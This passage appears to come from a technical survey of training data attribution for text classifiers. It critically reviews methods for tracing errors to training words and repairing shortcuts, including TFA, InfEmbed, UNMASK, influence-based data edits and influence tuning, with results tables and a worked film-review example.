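Adding up the shares of all tokens can hide the important ones. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* demonstrated this with a language model of 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on invented facts. In one task, the training documents teach that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so the documents about that function are the only possible source of a correct answer. The measure is the share of these documents that a method ranks at the top. With 50 documents for each of 50 facts, and an equal number of distracting documents that imitate the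 wording of the question, the plain gradient dot product gave these results:

| Gradient of the training text | All tokens | Ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The first change replaces the average over all tokens with an average over the ten highest scores. The second concerns the loss. The paper replaces the usual −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the token, with −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The two gradients differ only in size:

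∇(−log *p*) = (1 − *p*) · ∇(−log(*p*/(1 − *p*)))

If the model has learned a fact so well that *p* is 0.99, the ordinary loss shrinks the decisive token's gradient by a factor of 100. A second task involved rules for sending objects to different queues. With the ordinary loss, the names of objects scored highest in one relevant document, which ranked 1,499th of 1,500. Using the log-odds instead gave the highest scores to the words for the outcome and raised the document to 12th.

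Combining both changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points on average, depending on the method. But on a separate benchmark of real facts, keeping only the top ten tokens changed the retraining result by at most six points in either direction, while the log-odds still helped. The number of tokens to keep is also a new setting to choose, and in practice there are no known sources to tune it on.

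A text classifier has one loss per text, so there is no average over next-word losses, but the shares of its words can still cancel, like the −0.16 and +0.08 in the linear model. The factor 1 − *p* also applies to the gold label of a training text. If a model gives "i loved this film" a probability of 0.99 for positive, that sentence will have little influence at the end of training, even if it did much to teach the model the word. Using the log-odds would rank such sentences higher. This helps to find where the model learned a link, but not what would change if the finished model gave the sentence more weight. The paper's experiments use only language models, so the benefit for classifiers is a guess.

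*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) scores training tokens using two copies of a language model, one trained slightly towards a generated text and the other slightly away from it. Each training token's score is how much its probability differs between the two copies. For a generated sentence about ancient Rome that includes the phrase "centered on the city of Rome", the method marked the same phrase in a training text. Berdoz and colleagues say they haven't established the causal role of the marked tokens. The score also requires a model that predicts every token, so it does not apply directly to a classifier.

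### From one error to a pattern

Even a correctly identified word in one training text explains only how that text contributed to one error. To find artifacts, Pezeshkpour and colleagues look for words that recur across many influential training examples, an approach they call training-feature attribution (TFA). TFA can use any method of ranking training examples to select the texts and any saliency method to score their words. They present the results in three ways.

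Heatmaps show the most and least influential training texts with their important tokens highlighted. They are meant for finding abstract patterns, such as shared wording, that a person has to recognize. A second method finds single words. It takes the top and bottom *k*% of the training texts ranked by influence, extracts the highest-scoring token from each text, and sorts these tokens by how often they appear.

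Such counts favour common words. Suppose "is" is the top token in 30 of 500 influential texts and in 30 of 500 texts without influence, while the exclamation mark is the top token in 20 of the influential texts and 2 of the others. Sorting by count puts "is" first, although only the exclamation mark distinguishes the two groups.

The third method trains a logistic regression to tell the most influential texts from the least influential ones by the words they contain, ignoring word order. Words with high weights are typical of influential texts. The regression needs no gradients for individual tokens.

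Pezeshkpour and colleagues combine these tools in a procedure:

1. Choose a validation set, either an ordinary held-out sample or a small set of deliberately difficult texts.
2. Compute saliency, influential training examples and TFA scores for the texts in it.
3. Collect the important tokens over the whole set to find suspicious words, and inspect heatmaps to find suspicious patterns.
4. Test each suspicion by changing the validation texts and observing the predictions.

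Meng and colleagues start with one misclassified text and one salient word. This procedure starts with many texts and traces the predictions themselves, so it can reveal a word even if that word is only the second or third most salient in each text.

### Recovering known artifacts

The first test used the ratings that appear in some IMDB reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 reviews that contained a rating. Deleting the rating changed 9% of the predictions, and replacing a rating *r* with 10 − *r* changed 34%. They then checked whether each method's five highest-ranked tokens included a number from 1 to 10.

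The HANS test used a model trained on 10,000 MNLI pairs and examined cases in which it wrongly predicted entailment for pairs with high lexical overlap. An explanation method succeeded if the top-ranked token in the influential training pair occurred in both the premise and the hypothesis.

| Method | IMDB: rating in top five | HANS: top token shared |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradient on the test text | 64.0% | – |
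| Integrated gradients on the test text | 78.0% | – |
| Influence, all tokens weighted equally | 0.0% | 32.0% |
| TFA: similarity + gradient | 84.0% | 71.6% |
| TFA: similarity + integrated gradients | 53.0% | 80.9% |
| TFA: similarity + discriminator | 99.0% | – |
| TFA: influence + gradient | 98.0% | 37.9% |
| TFA: influence + integrated gradients | 78.0% | 39.5% |
| TFA: influence + discriminator | 48.0% | – |

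"Similarity" is the Euclidean distance between the model's internal vectors, and "influence" is a version of influence functions that keeps high-loss outliers from dominating. To save computation, the influence measure uses only BERT's last layer, an approach that gave poor rankings in the deletion tests of Yeh and colleagues.

The best TFA variants beat integrated gradients on IMDB by about 20 points, but two of the six did much worse. The variants also rank differently across tasks, so a developer with a new dataset wouldn't know which to choose. For example, influence with gradients found ratings in 98% of reviews but a shared token in only 38% of inference pairs. The best variant on IMDB computes no gradients. It finds reviews with similar internal vectors and then compares their vocabulary, so its success is little evidence of whether tracing saliency through the training set works.

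The IMDB figures also measure an easier task than finding the cause of an error. Inverting the rating left about two thirds of the predictions unchanged, yet a method gets full credit for listing the rating in those reviews. The rating may still have contributed to some of those predictions, since removing or changing it lowered the model's confidence.

On HANS, picking tokens from the influential pairs with equal weighting instead of word scores succeeds 32% of the time, and gradients add only 6 points. Similarity may do better partly because it retrieves pairs with more overlap, where almost any token is shared. The paper doesn't report the equal-weighting figure for similarity, so it's unclear how much the word scores contribute to its results.

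### Finding artifacts that nobody had reported

Finding something new is a harder test of the procedure. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a classifier on 5,000 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. The influential examples differed between correct and incorrect predictions, but the researchers found no obvious anomaly when they read them. Saliency collected over the misclassified tweets identified the tokens ".", "you", "@", "the", ":" and "&". TFA identified "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". They then masked each of these tokens in tweets that contained it.

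| Masked token | Predictions changed | Masked token | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | 33.3% | ":" | 11.1% |
| you | 13.6% | "@" | 10.5% |
| the | 12.7% | "!" | 7.6% |
| is | 12.5% | "&" | 7.1% |
| "." | 12.1% | trash | 5.0% |
| A random token | 1.8% | | |

Every listed token had more effect than a random one, so the lists did contain tokens the model used. TFA was not clearly better at finding them, since it found both the token with the largest effect, "white", and the one with the smallest, "trash". The description suggests that the masking covered every occurrence of a token in a tweet. If so, masking full stops and other frequent tokens also removed more text than the random baseline did. The table doesn't separate changes towards toxic from changes away from it, so it doesn't show which label a token favoured.

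Their last dataset was BoolQ, in which the model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. For the misclassified question "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training question was "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?". The two questions have the same form but different subjects. The discriminator weights also suggest that the shared wording mattered. For half of the test questions containing "same", that word had one of the ten highest weights, even though each discriminator was trained on only 20 texts.

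Pezeshkpour and colleagues reworded the questions to check whether the form mattered. "Is X and Y the same?" has the same answer as the original, but 10% of the predictions changed. "Is X different from Y?" has the opposite answer, so all predictions should have changed, but only 23% did. The predictions evidently depended little on the difference between "same" and "different". It is harder to tell whether the model relied on the form of the question or failed to interpret it. They point out that the form does not correlate with either answer in the data, so it does not meet their own definition of an artifact.

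### Nine students look for planted words

In both cases the researchers interpreted the results themselves. They also ran a small user study with nine graduate students from their own institutions, all experienced with similar models. The study used IMDB training reviews with three kinds of planted artifacts: neutral adjectives inserted into positive reviews, common first names substituted into positive reviews, and male pronouns in positive reviews but female pronouns in negative ones. These words nearly determined the label in training but were unreliable predictors of it in the test set.

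Each student did three tasks, each with a different method and a different kind of artifact. In each task they saw ten misclassified reviews with explanations, named the most likely artifacts and said which label each one favoured. They could also type their own texts and see the model's prediction.

| Explanation | Planted artifacts found | Correct label named | Model queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
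| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 100% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients on the test review | 31.6% | 100% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| TFA (influence + gradient) | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The clearest result is that students who saw only training examples mostly gave up early, which confirms that people rarely spot the relevant word in a list of whole reviews. The difference between saliency and TFA is less certain, because each method had only nine sessions and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Students with TFA also queried the model more often and worked about two minutes longer, so part of their success may come from testing more ideas. They may have tested more because TFA suggested better ones.

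The task was easier than real error analysis in that the students knew that artifacts existed and that they were words linked to sentiment. Even with the best method, they still missed more than half of the artifacts.

### Which errors to analyze together

All these tests depend on a validation set that exposes the fault. Every IMDB test review had a rating, HANS was designed to reveal reliance on overlap, and the planted words were in the test reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call this requirement the biggest caveat to their approach. An ordinary held-out sample comes from the same source as the training data, so a model that relies on an artifact usually still gets the right answer. A model that relies on ratings will do well on other IMDB reviews but fail on reviews from a site that doesn't allow ratings. Someone has to suspect the problem, or collect texts from the new site, before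 TFA can trace it.

Ordinary misclassified texts avoid part of this difficulty because each one is a known error, but their causes vary. If "best" causes 15 of 90 errors, actors' names cause 10 and the other 65 have other causes, a count over all 90 may hide both patterns.

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to group errors by cause. It treats two errors as having the same cause if the training examples influence them similarly. One could list the influence of every training example on each test text and compare the lists, but each list would be as long as the training set. The paper's method, InfEmbed, instead gives each text a short vector by approximating the inverse Hessian with a small number of directions. The dot product of two vectors estimates the influence of one text on the other. K-means, a standard clustering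 method, then groups the test texts by their vectors.

For the last layer alone, two texts tend to fall into the same group if this product is high:

(**y** − **p**) · (**y**′ − **p**′) × **h** · **h**′

Here **y** has a 1 for the gold label and 0 for the others, **p** contains the model's probabilities, and **h** is the internal vector before the output layer. Primed symbols refer to the second text. Suppose the model gives two negative reviews a probability of 0.8 for positive. The first factor is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28. If the second text is instead a positive review with a probability of 0.8 for negative, the factor is −1.28. If it is a negative review correctly classified with a probability of 0.95, the factor is only 0.08. The method therefore tends to separate opposite kinds of error from each other, and errors from confident correct predictions, without a special rule.

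A user can set the number of groups or ask for groups that exceed a certain size and fall below a certain accuracy. In the second case, the method keeps splitting groups until it finds some that qualify or the groups become too small. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on two benchmarks. However, their definition of a cause depends on the accuracy of the influence estimates. Two errors can also have similar influences because the texts are on the same subject.

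InfEmbed groups errors but doesn't mark words. A reasonable approach would be to form the groups first and then count the responsible training words in each. In the example above, "best" could be the most common responsible word in a group of 15 errors even though it was rare among all 90.

### Causes that are missing from the test input

Some errors occur because the test text lacks a feature the model relies on. If nearly all favourable training reviews contain a high rating, the model may label a favourable review without one as negative. The method of Meng and colleagues starts with saliency on the test review, which can't highlight a missing rating, so it would start from the wrong words. TFA could still highlight the ratings in the training reviews.

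Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, showed this with images. They added a red square to the training images of sheep but not cows, then fine-tuned a network to tell the two apart. The network often labelled sheep without the square as cows. Grad-CAM, a common saliency method for images, highlighted the sheep in a misclassified picture, which did not reveal the cause. Tracing the prediction back to the training data led to images of sheep with the square, and the map of the most influential one highlighted the square.

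They measure the influence of a training image by the cosine between its gradient and that of the test image, and differentiate this number with respect to the training image's pixels to map which pixels affect it most. They used the same calculation to explain an ordinary error, in which a different network had labelled a sheep as a dog. One of the two most harmful training images showed a dalmatian, which resembled the sheep. The other showed a dog and a sheep together, and the map highlighted the dog.

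Bacha and George also tested whether the marked regions matter for learning, a check the text studies mostly left out. For each of 50 test images, they chose the 20 most helpful images from a pool outside the training set. They kept only the most influential pixels of each helpful image, replaced the rest with an average colour, trained the network on the result for one step, and measured the change in loss on the test image. They did the same with randomly chosen pixels.

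| Pixels kept | Change in loss, most influential pixels | Change in loss, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The marked pixels lowered the loss more than random ones, and the difference was statistically significant up to 60%. But keeping 20% of the marked pixels helped less than keeping 10%, which suggests that the filled-in images themselves affect the result. Bacha and George call the check retraining, but it is a single extra training step. It therefore supports the claim that these pixels affect what the network would learn next from the image, but is weaker evidence of what the network had learned from its original training images.

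The check would be easy to adapt to text. For the film review, one could mask all but "best" and a few other high-scoring words in a traced sentence, take one training step, and see whether the saliency of "best" rises more than it does when the unmasked words are chosen at random.

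## Testing a diagnosis and repairing the model

The calculation for the film review leads to two claims: the model labelled the review positive because of "best", and it learned to associate the word with positive reviews from certain training sentences. Changing the review can test the first claim, but testing the second requires changing the training set and training a new model.

### Three tests for "best"

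The quickest test is to mask the suspected word. Masking "best" in the simplified review from earlier corrects the label. This shows that the label depended on "best" in this text, unless the gap in the sentence caused the change. Masking the other words one at a time helps check for that. In the hate-speech experiment, masking a random token changed only 1.8% of the predictions. If the label had stayed positive, "best" might still have contributed, because "enjoying" could have been enough on its own.

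Replacing the word without changing the sentence's meaning avoids leaving a gap, as when "only" replaced "best" earlier. If the model now gives the right label, it had relied on "best" where the word expressed no praise. But "only" may itself be associated with negative reviews, so "surest" and "one" are worth trying too. If every substitute corrects the label, "best" is the likely cause.

To test the claim about the training data, one removes the five traced sentences, retrains the model, and checks whether swapping "best" for "only" now makes less difference. Both versions, with and without the five sentences, need to be trained with several random seeds. As a control, another set of models should be trained without five other favourable sentences containing "best", chosen at random. If removing these has the same effect, the ranking was no more useful than a keyword search.

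Both removals may well have no measurable effect. In *FastIF*, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) found that misclassified examples tend to have a few very helpful training examples and many moderately harmful ones. Han and colleagues removed 10% of the training set in their test, whereas five sentences out of 10,000 are only 0.05%. A null result would mean that the link between "best" and praise doesn't depend on those five sentences, but the link could still come from hundreds of others or from pretraining.

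Relabelling a traced example has a larger effect than removing it. In the four-text linear model, "best" has a weight of 0.8. Removing text 1 ("best", labelled +1) lowers the weight to 0.667, while changing its label to −1 lowers it to 0. The influence formula predicts the effect of relabelling exactly. Text 1 has an influence of +0.32 with its original label and −2.88 with the new one, and (−2.88 − 0.32)/4 = −0.8. The prediction is exact because relabelling, unlike removal, does not change the curvature of the loss in this model. In a network, relabelling does change it.

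Relabelling a traced training sentence is a repair if its original label was wrong. Changing a correct label adds an error to the data, so it is only an experiment. *InfFeed* (2024) mentions several earlier methods that relabel training examples by influence, two of which handle only numeric data.

Zhang and colleagues ran a removal test in both directions, on much larger pieces of training data. They divided the fine-tuning of a language model on CivilComments into ten stages and estimated how much each stage helped the model to predict a demographic label (whether a comment mentions a group such as a religion) instead of toxicity. The model gave the demographic label a lower probability when they retrained it without the three stages that helped most, and a higher probability when they retrained it without the two stages that had a negative effect. A similar test for "best" would remove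 the sentences that raise its saliency in one run and those that lower it in another. Opposite changes in the two runs would be hard to explain by chance or by the smaller training set.

| Test | Result that supports the diagnosis | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mask "best" | The label becomes negative | Whether the model reacted to the gap |
| Replace "best" with several neutral words | The label becomes negative each time | Whether other reviews with the idiom have the same problem |
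| Remove the traced sentences and retrain | "Best" matters less than after removing random sentences that contain it | How much of the association comes from elsewhere |

### From one edit to a statistical test

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) extends the editing test to whole datasets. It sets the most demanding standard so far for showing that a text classifier uses a shortcut, but it starts from patterns in the training data rather than from an error. The main experiment used MNLI, with BERT and RoBERTa each trained from three seeds.

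The language model GPT-4o read 5,000 MNLI pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. It wrote each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair. One rule checks whether the hypothesis contains "never", "no", "not" or another word from a fixed list. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the rules against the pairs they came from, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. Discarding duplicates and broken rules reduced the 625 candidates to 172.

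Ravuru and Srivastava then counted how often each rule was true for each label and kept a rule only if the association was significant in 70% of the pairs and again in the remaining 30%. They also required an odds ratio of at least 1.5. For example, the negation rule is true for 31.6% of contradictions and, according to the paper's other figures, for about 14% of pairs with other labels. The odds are 0.316/0.684 = 0.46 and 0.14/0.86 = 0.16, so the ratio is a little under 3 (the paper gives 2.86). They merged the surviving rules that tended to be true for the same pairs, then selected ten by strength, frequency and precision.

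To check whether the model uses a rule, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o edit the pairs to make a rule false while keeping the gold label. A program checked that the rule was now false, and Qwen3-32B labelled the edited pair without seeing the original label. Rejected edits went back to GPT-4o with feedback. For each accepted edit they computed

shift = *p*(rule's label | edited pair) − *p*(rule's label | original pair)

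The model counts as exploiting a rule if the average shift is below −3 percentage points and a paired *t*-test gives *p* < 0.01. By this standard, BERT exploited nine of the ten rules and RoBERTa six, with the same verdicts on all three seeds. Half of the rules are enough to show the range:

| When the rule is true | Label | Odds ratio | Average shift, points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
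| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis contains a negation word | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Premise has "there", "is", "was" or "are"; hypothesis has "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| Premise has "always", "all" or "every"; hypothesis has "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

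The rule in the last row has the strongest association in the data, yet it failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude correctly that a high odds ratio does not guarantee exploitation, but this rule is a poor example. Its average shift was larger than that of two rules that passed, and it failed because there were only 27 usable edits. The *t* statistic is the standardized effect times the square root of the number of edits, here 0.316 × √27 = 1.64. With the same effect and about 70 edits, it would have been significant. A result of "not exploited" can simply mean that there were too few examples to tell.

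The edits aren't perfect either. In the paper's worked example, a hypothesis about temples in Nepal says that "no one" knows a construction style, and the edited version says that the temples "cannot" take a certain form because the style is "unknown". This edit makes the negation rule false because the rule's list contains "can't" but not "cannot". The hypothesis is still negated, so if BERT treats the two spellings alike, the shift understates how much BERT relies on negation. The same edit makes three other rules false, so Ravuru and Srivastava call the shift an upper bound on what any one rule contributes. However, a human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits had kept their gold label.

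### Why the procedure found nothing in film reviews

Ravuru and Srivastava also trained BERT on SST-2 and on IMDB, with one seed each. Ten rules per dataset passed the statistical filter, nearly all of them lists of sentiment words. One of the two SST-2 rules that include "best" groups it with "terrific", "perfect" and three similar words, and 86% of the texts that contain any of the six are positive. This suggests that roughly one in seven texts with such words is negative, though, judging by the paper's percentages, the figure is based on only about 19 texts.

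Only five SST-2 rules and eight IMDB rules had enough texts for the editing test. BERT exploited none of the 13, with average shifts of −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 on IMDB. The paper doesn't name the five SST-2 rules, so the test may not have covered "best".

Ravuru and Srivastava expected this outcome, since sentiment words express what the task measures and so go with the label. That is a good reason to let a model use these words, but it doesn't explain why removing them leaves the prediction unchanged. In their appendix, they suggest instead that the models have learned to ignore these correlations. But a classifier is unlikely to get 92% of IMDB reviews right while ignoring words like "excellent" and "terrible". When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions associated with the eight IMDB rules from the model's internal vectors, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%, though this may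 have removed more than information about those words.

The choice of texts is a more likely explanation. On MNLI, they edited pairs whose gold label was the one the rule predicts, and the edit had to preserve that label. If they did the same for sentiment, GPT-4o rewrote favourable reviews to remove "best" while keeping them favourable. Its instructions also ruled out just replacing the word with a synonym, so it had to express the praise another way. The model then has plenty of other evidence for "positive". Suppose "best" adds 2.0 to the positive logit and the rest of the review adds 5.0. Even deleting "best" would lower the probability only from 0.999 to 0.993, far less than the 3 points required. In the simplified "best way" review, deleting a word with the same weight lowers it by 46 points.

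The null result therefore doesn't rule out that "best" misled the model. Diagnosing the film review requires evidence from negative texts that contain the word, and the editing test probably left these out. An earlier step in the procedure does examine such texts. It takes texts whose gold label contradicts a rule and compares how often the model predicts the rule's label when the rule is true and when it is false. According to the appendix, all eight IMDB rules passed this screen, so positive words in negative reviews were associated with wrong positive labels, and negative words in positive reviews with wrong negative labels. Reviews that mix praise and criticism are harder to classify anyway, which could account for part of the difference.

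For reviews, a narrower diagnosis is also easier to test. It is difficult to test whether the model relies on "best", because an editor can rarely take the word out of a favourable review without removing praise or adding some back. Testing whether the model treats "the best way to" as praise is much easier. One can collect negative reviews that contain the idiom, replace "best" with "only" or "surest", and test the average shift as Ravuru and Srivastava did for inference.

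### Rebalancing the data with verified rules

Ravuru and Srivastava also used the rules to group training texts for the repair. For each exploited rule, they made a group for each combination of a label and whether the rule was true or false. They drew the same number of texts from each group, so that the rule no longer predicted the label within the texts drawn for it. They then compared several ways of using the groups.

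Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the output layer, using the balanced texts. Product of experts (PoE) trains the classifier together with a small model whose only input is which rules are true of the text. Because the small model already accounts for the shortcuts, the classifier gains less from learning them.

A weighted version of PoE worked best for natural language inference. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS and gained 4.1 points. Much of the fault remained in BERT, however. On HANS pairs where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise but doesn't follow from it, BERT's accuracy rose from 1.4% to only 19.3%.

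On CivilComments, they measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about eight demographic groups and reported the lowest of the 16 values:

| Model | Ordinary training | DFR with automatic rules |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| RoBERTa | 55.7% | 72.1% |

Earlier work by Kirichenko and others had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, so the automatic rules did at least as well. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%, apparently because improving the worst group added some error in easier ones.

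The ranking of DFR and PoE reversed between the two tasks. DFR was no better than ordinary training on HANS, and it lowered BERT's score on MNLI by 3.4 points. Yet when Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the editing test on BERT after DFR, the average shifts were 62% smaller. A repair can make a model less sensitive to a shortcut in edited texts without correcting the errors that the shortcut was supposed to explain, which is a good reason to measure both sensitivity and errors.

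It is also unclear how much the editing test contributed to the repair. For BERT on CivilComments, one of the ten rules failed a stricter version of the test, in which the edit removed only that rule. Leaving that rule out raised the worst-group accuracy under DFR from 70.7% to 71.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds.

The test also cannot show which words a model *should* use. One of the verified rules for CivilComments matches insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing it had the largest effect of all, at 66.8 points on BERT. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, much as praise is part of what makes a review positive, but the procedure treats insults as a shortcut to be balanced away.

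### Altering training examples to cause errors

Meng and colleagues tested their influence scores by trying to make a model fail. For each test text, they picked a training example and replaced one of its words with a synonym, choosing the change that should most reduce the saliency of the word supporting the gold label. In their example, "perfect" becomes "flawless" in a favourable training review. They tried synonyms for the word with the highest influence score and for five random words, and kept the best replacement. By the paper's definition of influence, the printed formulas select changes with the opposite effect, so anyone reimplementing the search would need to reverse the sign. After doing this for the whole test set, they retrained BERT on the altered data.

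| Altered examples per test text | IMDB accuracy | AG News accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| 1 | 68.1% | 76.8% |
| 2 | 52.0% | 63.3% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 36.2% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 6.9% |

Altering one training example per test text can be a large intervention. IMDB has 25,000 test reviews and 25,000 training reviews, so the second row involves up to 25,000 changes, or one per training review on average. The last row involves up to half a million. The AG News result is more impressive because one change for each of its 7,600 test texts can affect at most 6% of the 120,000 training texts, and accuracy still fell by nearly 18 points.

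Random damage to the training data would push a two-label classifier's accuracy towards 50%, not 0%. The changes must have moved the predictions the way Meng and colleagues intended, so the influence scores, taken together, correctly predict the direction of the effect.

The results are much weaker evidence about any single traced example, because the retrained model learns from all the changes at once. Suppose the change made for one favourable test review lowers that review's positive logit by 0.001, and each of the 12,499 changes made for the other favourable reviews lowers the same logit by 0.0002. The total drop is 2.5, enough to reverse many predictions, but the review's own change contributes only 0.04% of it. Accuracy would fall just as far if the method had matched the altered examples to the wrong test reviews, as long as the wrong and right reviews had the same label.

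A better test would alter one traced training example, retrain with several seeds and measure the effect only on the test text from which the example was traced. That effect may be too small to measure, in which case one could alter the top 50 examples for a single text. Either result should be compared with the effect of making the same number of synonym changes in random examples with the same label. Meng and colleagues report no such control, even for their full set of changes.

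### Altering training examples to fix errors

Meng and colleagues also used the same method to try to repair the model. For each error on a development set (labelled texts kept apart from both training and test data), they generated altered training examples meant to raise the saliency supporting the gold label or lower the saliency supporting the wrong one. They added these to the original training set and retrained the model.

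The best result was a gain of about one percentage point with four altered examples per error. On IMDB, one point is about 250 of the 25,000 test reviews, or roughly 15% of the model's errors. With more examples, the model overfitted the development set and accuracy dropped sharply. The paper is inconsistent about where the drop began, stating both that test accuracy rose as the number of examples went from 0 to 8 and that the best result came at 4. It seems safest to choose the number on fresh data, particularly as 4 appears to have been picked by looking at the test results.

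This time, the replacement could be an antonym as well as a synonym, and an altered example always keeps its original label. The training sentence "another best of the year selection" could turn into "another worst of the year selection", still labelled positive if the original was. Such a sentence weakens the model's reliance on "best" by training it to accept "worst" as praise. This may be one reason why adding more examples soon did harm.

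The experiment also lacks a simple baseline, in which the misclassified development texts are added to the training data with their gold labels and the model is retrained. For the film review, this would mean adding a negative sentence that contains "the best way to". If this baseline also gained a point, there would be little need to trace errors to training examples.

### More weight for helpful examples

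Guo and colleagues avoided retraining from scratch by taking a BERT-based model already trained on MNLI and fine-tuning it a little further on influential examples. Its accuracy on HANS rose by more than 5.8 points, about 2.5 points more than with their baseline. When they instead drew the influential examples from a labelled dataset that the model had never seen, accuracy rose by more than 5.9 points on HANS and 2.7 on ANLI, another set of inference pairs. These gains were 2.8 and 1.7 points larger than the baseline's.

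On the full MNLI training set, Guo and colleagues cut the time needed to find influential examples from over two hours per test pair to about a minute and a half. They searched only the 1,000 training pairs whose internal vectors were most similar to the test pair's, used settings that needed less computation for the Hessian, and spread the work over four graphics cards. But even the nearest 5,000 pairs included only about 20% of the most influential examples, and the nearest 50,000 included about 60%. This may not matter much for a repair, which needs only some useful examples, but a diagnosis based on such a search could miss the examples that mattered most.

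*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes HILDIF, a system that uses a fast approximation of influence functions to find the training examples behind a prediction and has a user judge whether their influence is justified. HILDIF then adds copies of the examples the user considers relevant, with some words replaced by synonyms, to increase their influence relative to the rest. A related system, CINCER, looks for wrong labels. When the model flags a new training example as possibly mislabeled, CINCER shows the user the older examples that most support that suspicion, and the user can relabel the new example, the old ones or both.

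For the film review, a HILDIF user would presumably reject "another best of the year selection" as irrelevant to the idiom. But HILDIF can only multiply examples already in the training set. If the set has no negative sentence with "the best way to", HILDIF has no example that would correct the error, and copying favourable uses of the idiom would make it worse.

### Training against a known shortcut

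Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, put influence into the training objective itself. Suppose someone suspects that a certain feature misleads the model. Take a training text with that feature, then compare two groups of training texts with the same label: group A has the feature too, and group B does not. If the feature is irrelevant, both groups should influence the text equally. Han and Tsvetkov penalize the difference:

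*J* = (average influence of group A − average influence of group B)²

Influence here is the gradient cosine, which ranges from −1 to 1. In one of the paper's examples, the averages differed by 0.15, which gives *J* = 0.0225. Training alternates between steps that lower the ordinary loss and steps that lower *J*. The *J* steps are slow because *J* contains gradients, so lowering it requires second derivatives.

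Embedding tuning, a version that needs less computation, uses only the gradient for the output weights of the gold label. This gradient is (*p* − 1)**h**, where *p* is the probability of the gold label and **h** is the text's internal vector. Dividing the gradient by its length leaves −**h**/|**h**|, so the influence becomes the cosine between the two texts' internal vectors. Lowering *J* then pushes texts with the same label to be about equally similar whether or not they share the feature.

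They tried both versions on tasks with a known shortcut. In TextLen, BERT had to tell short sentences from long ones, but in the training data 90% of the short sentences began with "Negative." and 90% of the long ones began with "Positive." In MSGS, the label depended on whether the main verb ended in "-ing", but the position of "the" and "a" nearly always predicted the same label in training. Both shortcuts were much less reliable in the test sets.

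| Training method | TextLen accuracy | MSGS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Fine-tuning with the shortcut deleted from the data | 85.0% | – |

Adversarial training penalizes the model if a second classifier can recover the shortcut from the model's internal vectors. Influence tuning clearly helped, but deleting the shortcut from the data worked better where it was possible.

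The method also requires information on which training texts contain the feature. Han and Tsvetkov repeated the experiment with this information for only 5% to 50% of the texts. Some runs failed even to fit the training set, and the reported averages exclude them. Among the rest, influence tuning averaged 93.6% on MSGS with information on half the texts, compared with 88.2% with information on all of them, so the averages must vary a good deal by chance.

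A developer can find texts that contain "best" with a simple search, but "best" is a relevant word, unlike a prefix. Influence tuning would push the model to treat favourable reviews with and without "best" alike, and so to ignore a word that is usually good evidence.

Penalizing saliency directly has the same drawback. One adds a term to the training loss:

loss + (λ/2) · (saliency of "best")²

Han and Tsvetkov cite three papers on supervising such importance scores, which can make models more accurate or help them learn more efficiently. In the four-text linear model, λ = 0.5 reduces this saliency from 0.8 to 0.44. The scores of the two texts that use "best" as praise fall by the same amount. The misclassified negative text that contains only "best" still has a positive score, +0.44. No value of λ makes that score negative, so the penalty weakens the correct predictions without fixing the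 error.

A linear model gives a word the same weight everywhere, so it can't lower the weight of "best" in one phrase alone. BERT could learn to lower the saliency of "best" only when it comes before "way to", but someone would have to mark the places in the training texts where the word should not count.

### Repairing one use of a word

For the film review, the repair most likely to work is probably to write or collect negative reviews that contain "the best way to" and add them to the training set. This would help the model learn to distinguish the idiom from ordinary praise. Rebalancing could do the same with a rule that is true only for the idiom, if the training set has enough examples with each label.

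The developer should keep some of the new idiom reviews out of training, along with a set of favourable reviews that use "best" as praise, and compare the model's accuracy on each set before and after the repair. If accuracy on the idiom reviews improves but the model now classifies "the best film of the year, though slow" as negative, it has only learned to treat "best" as weaker evidence of praise in every context.
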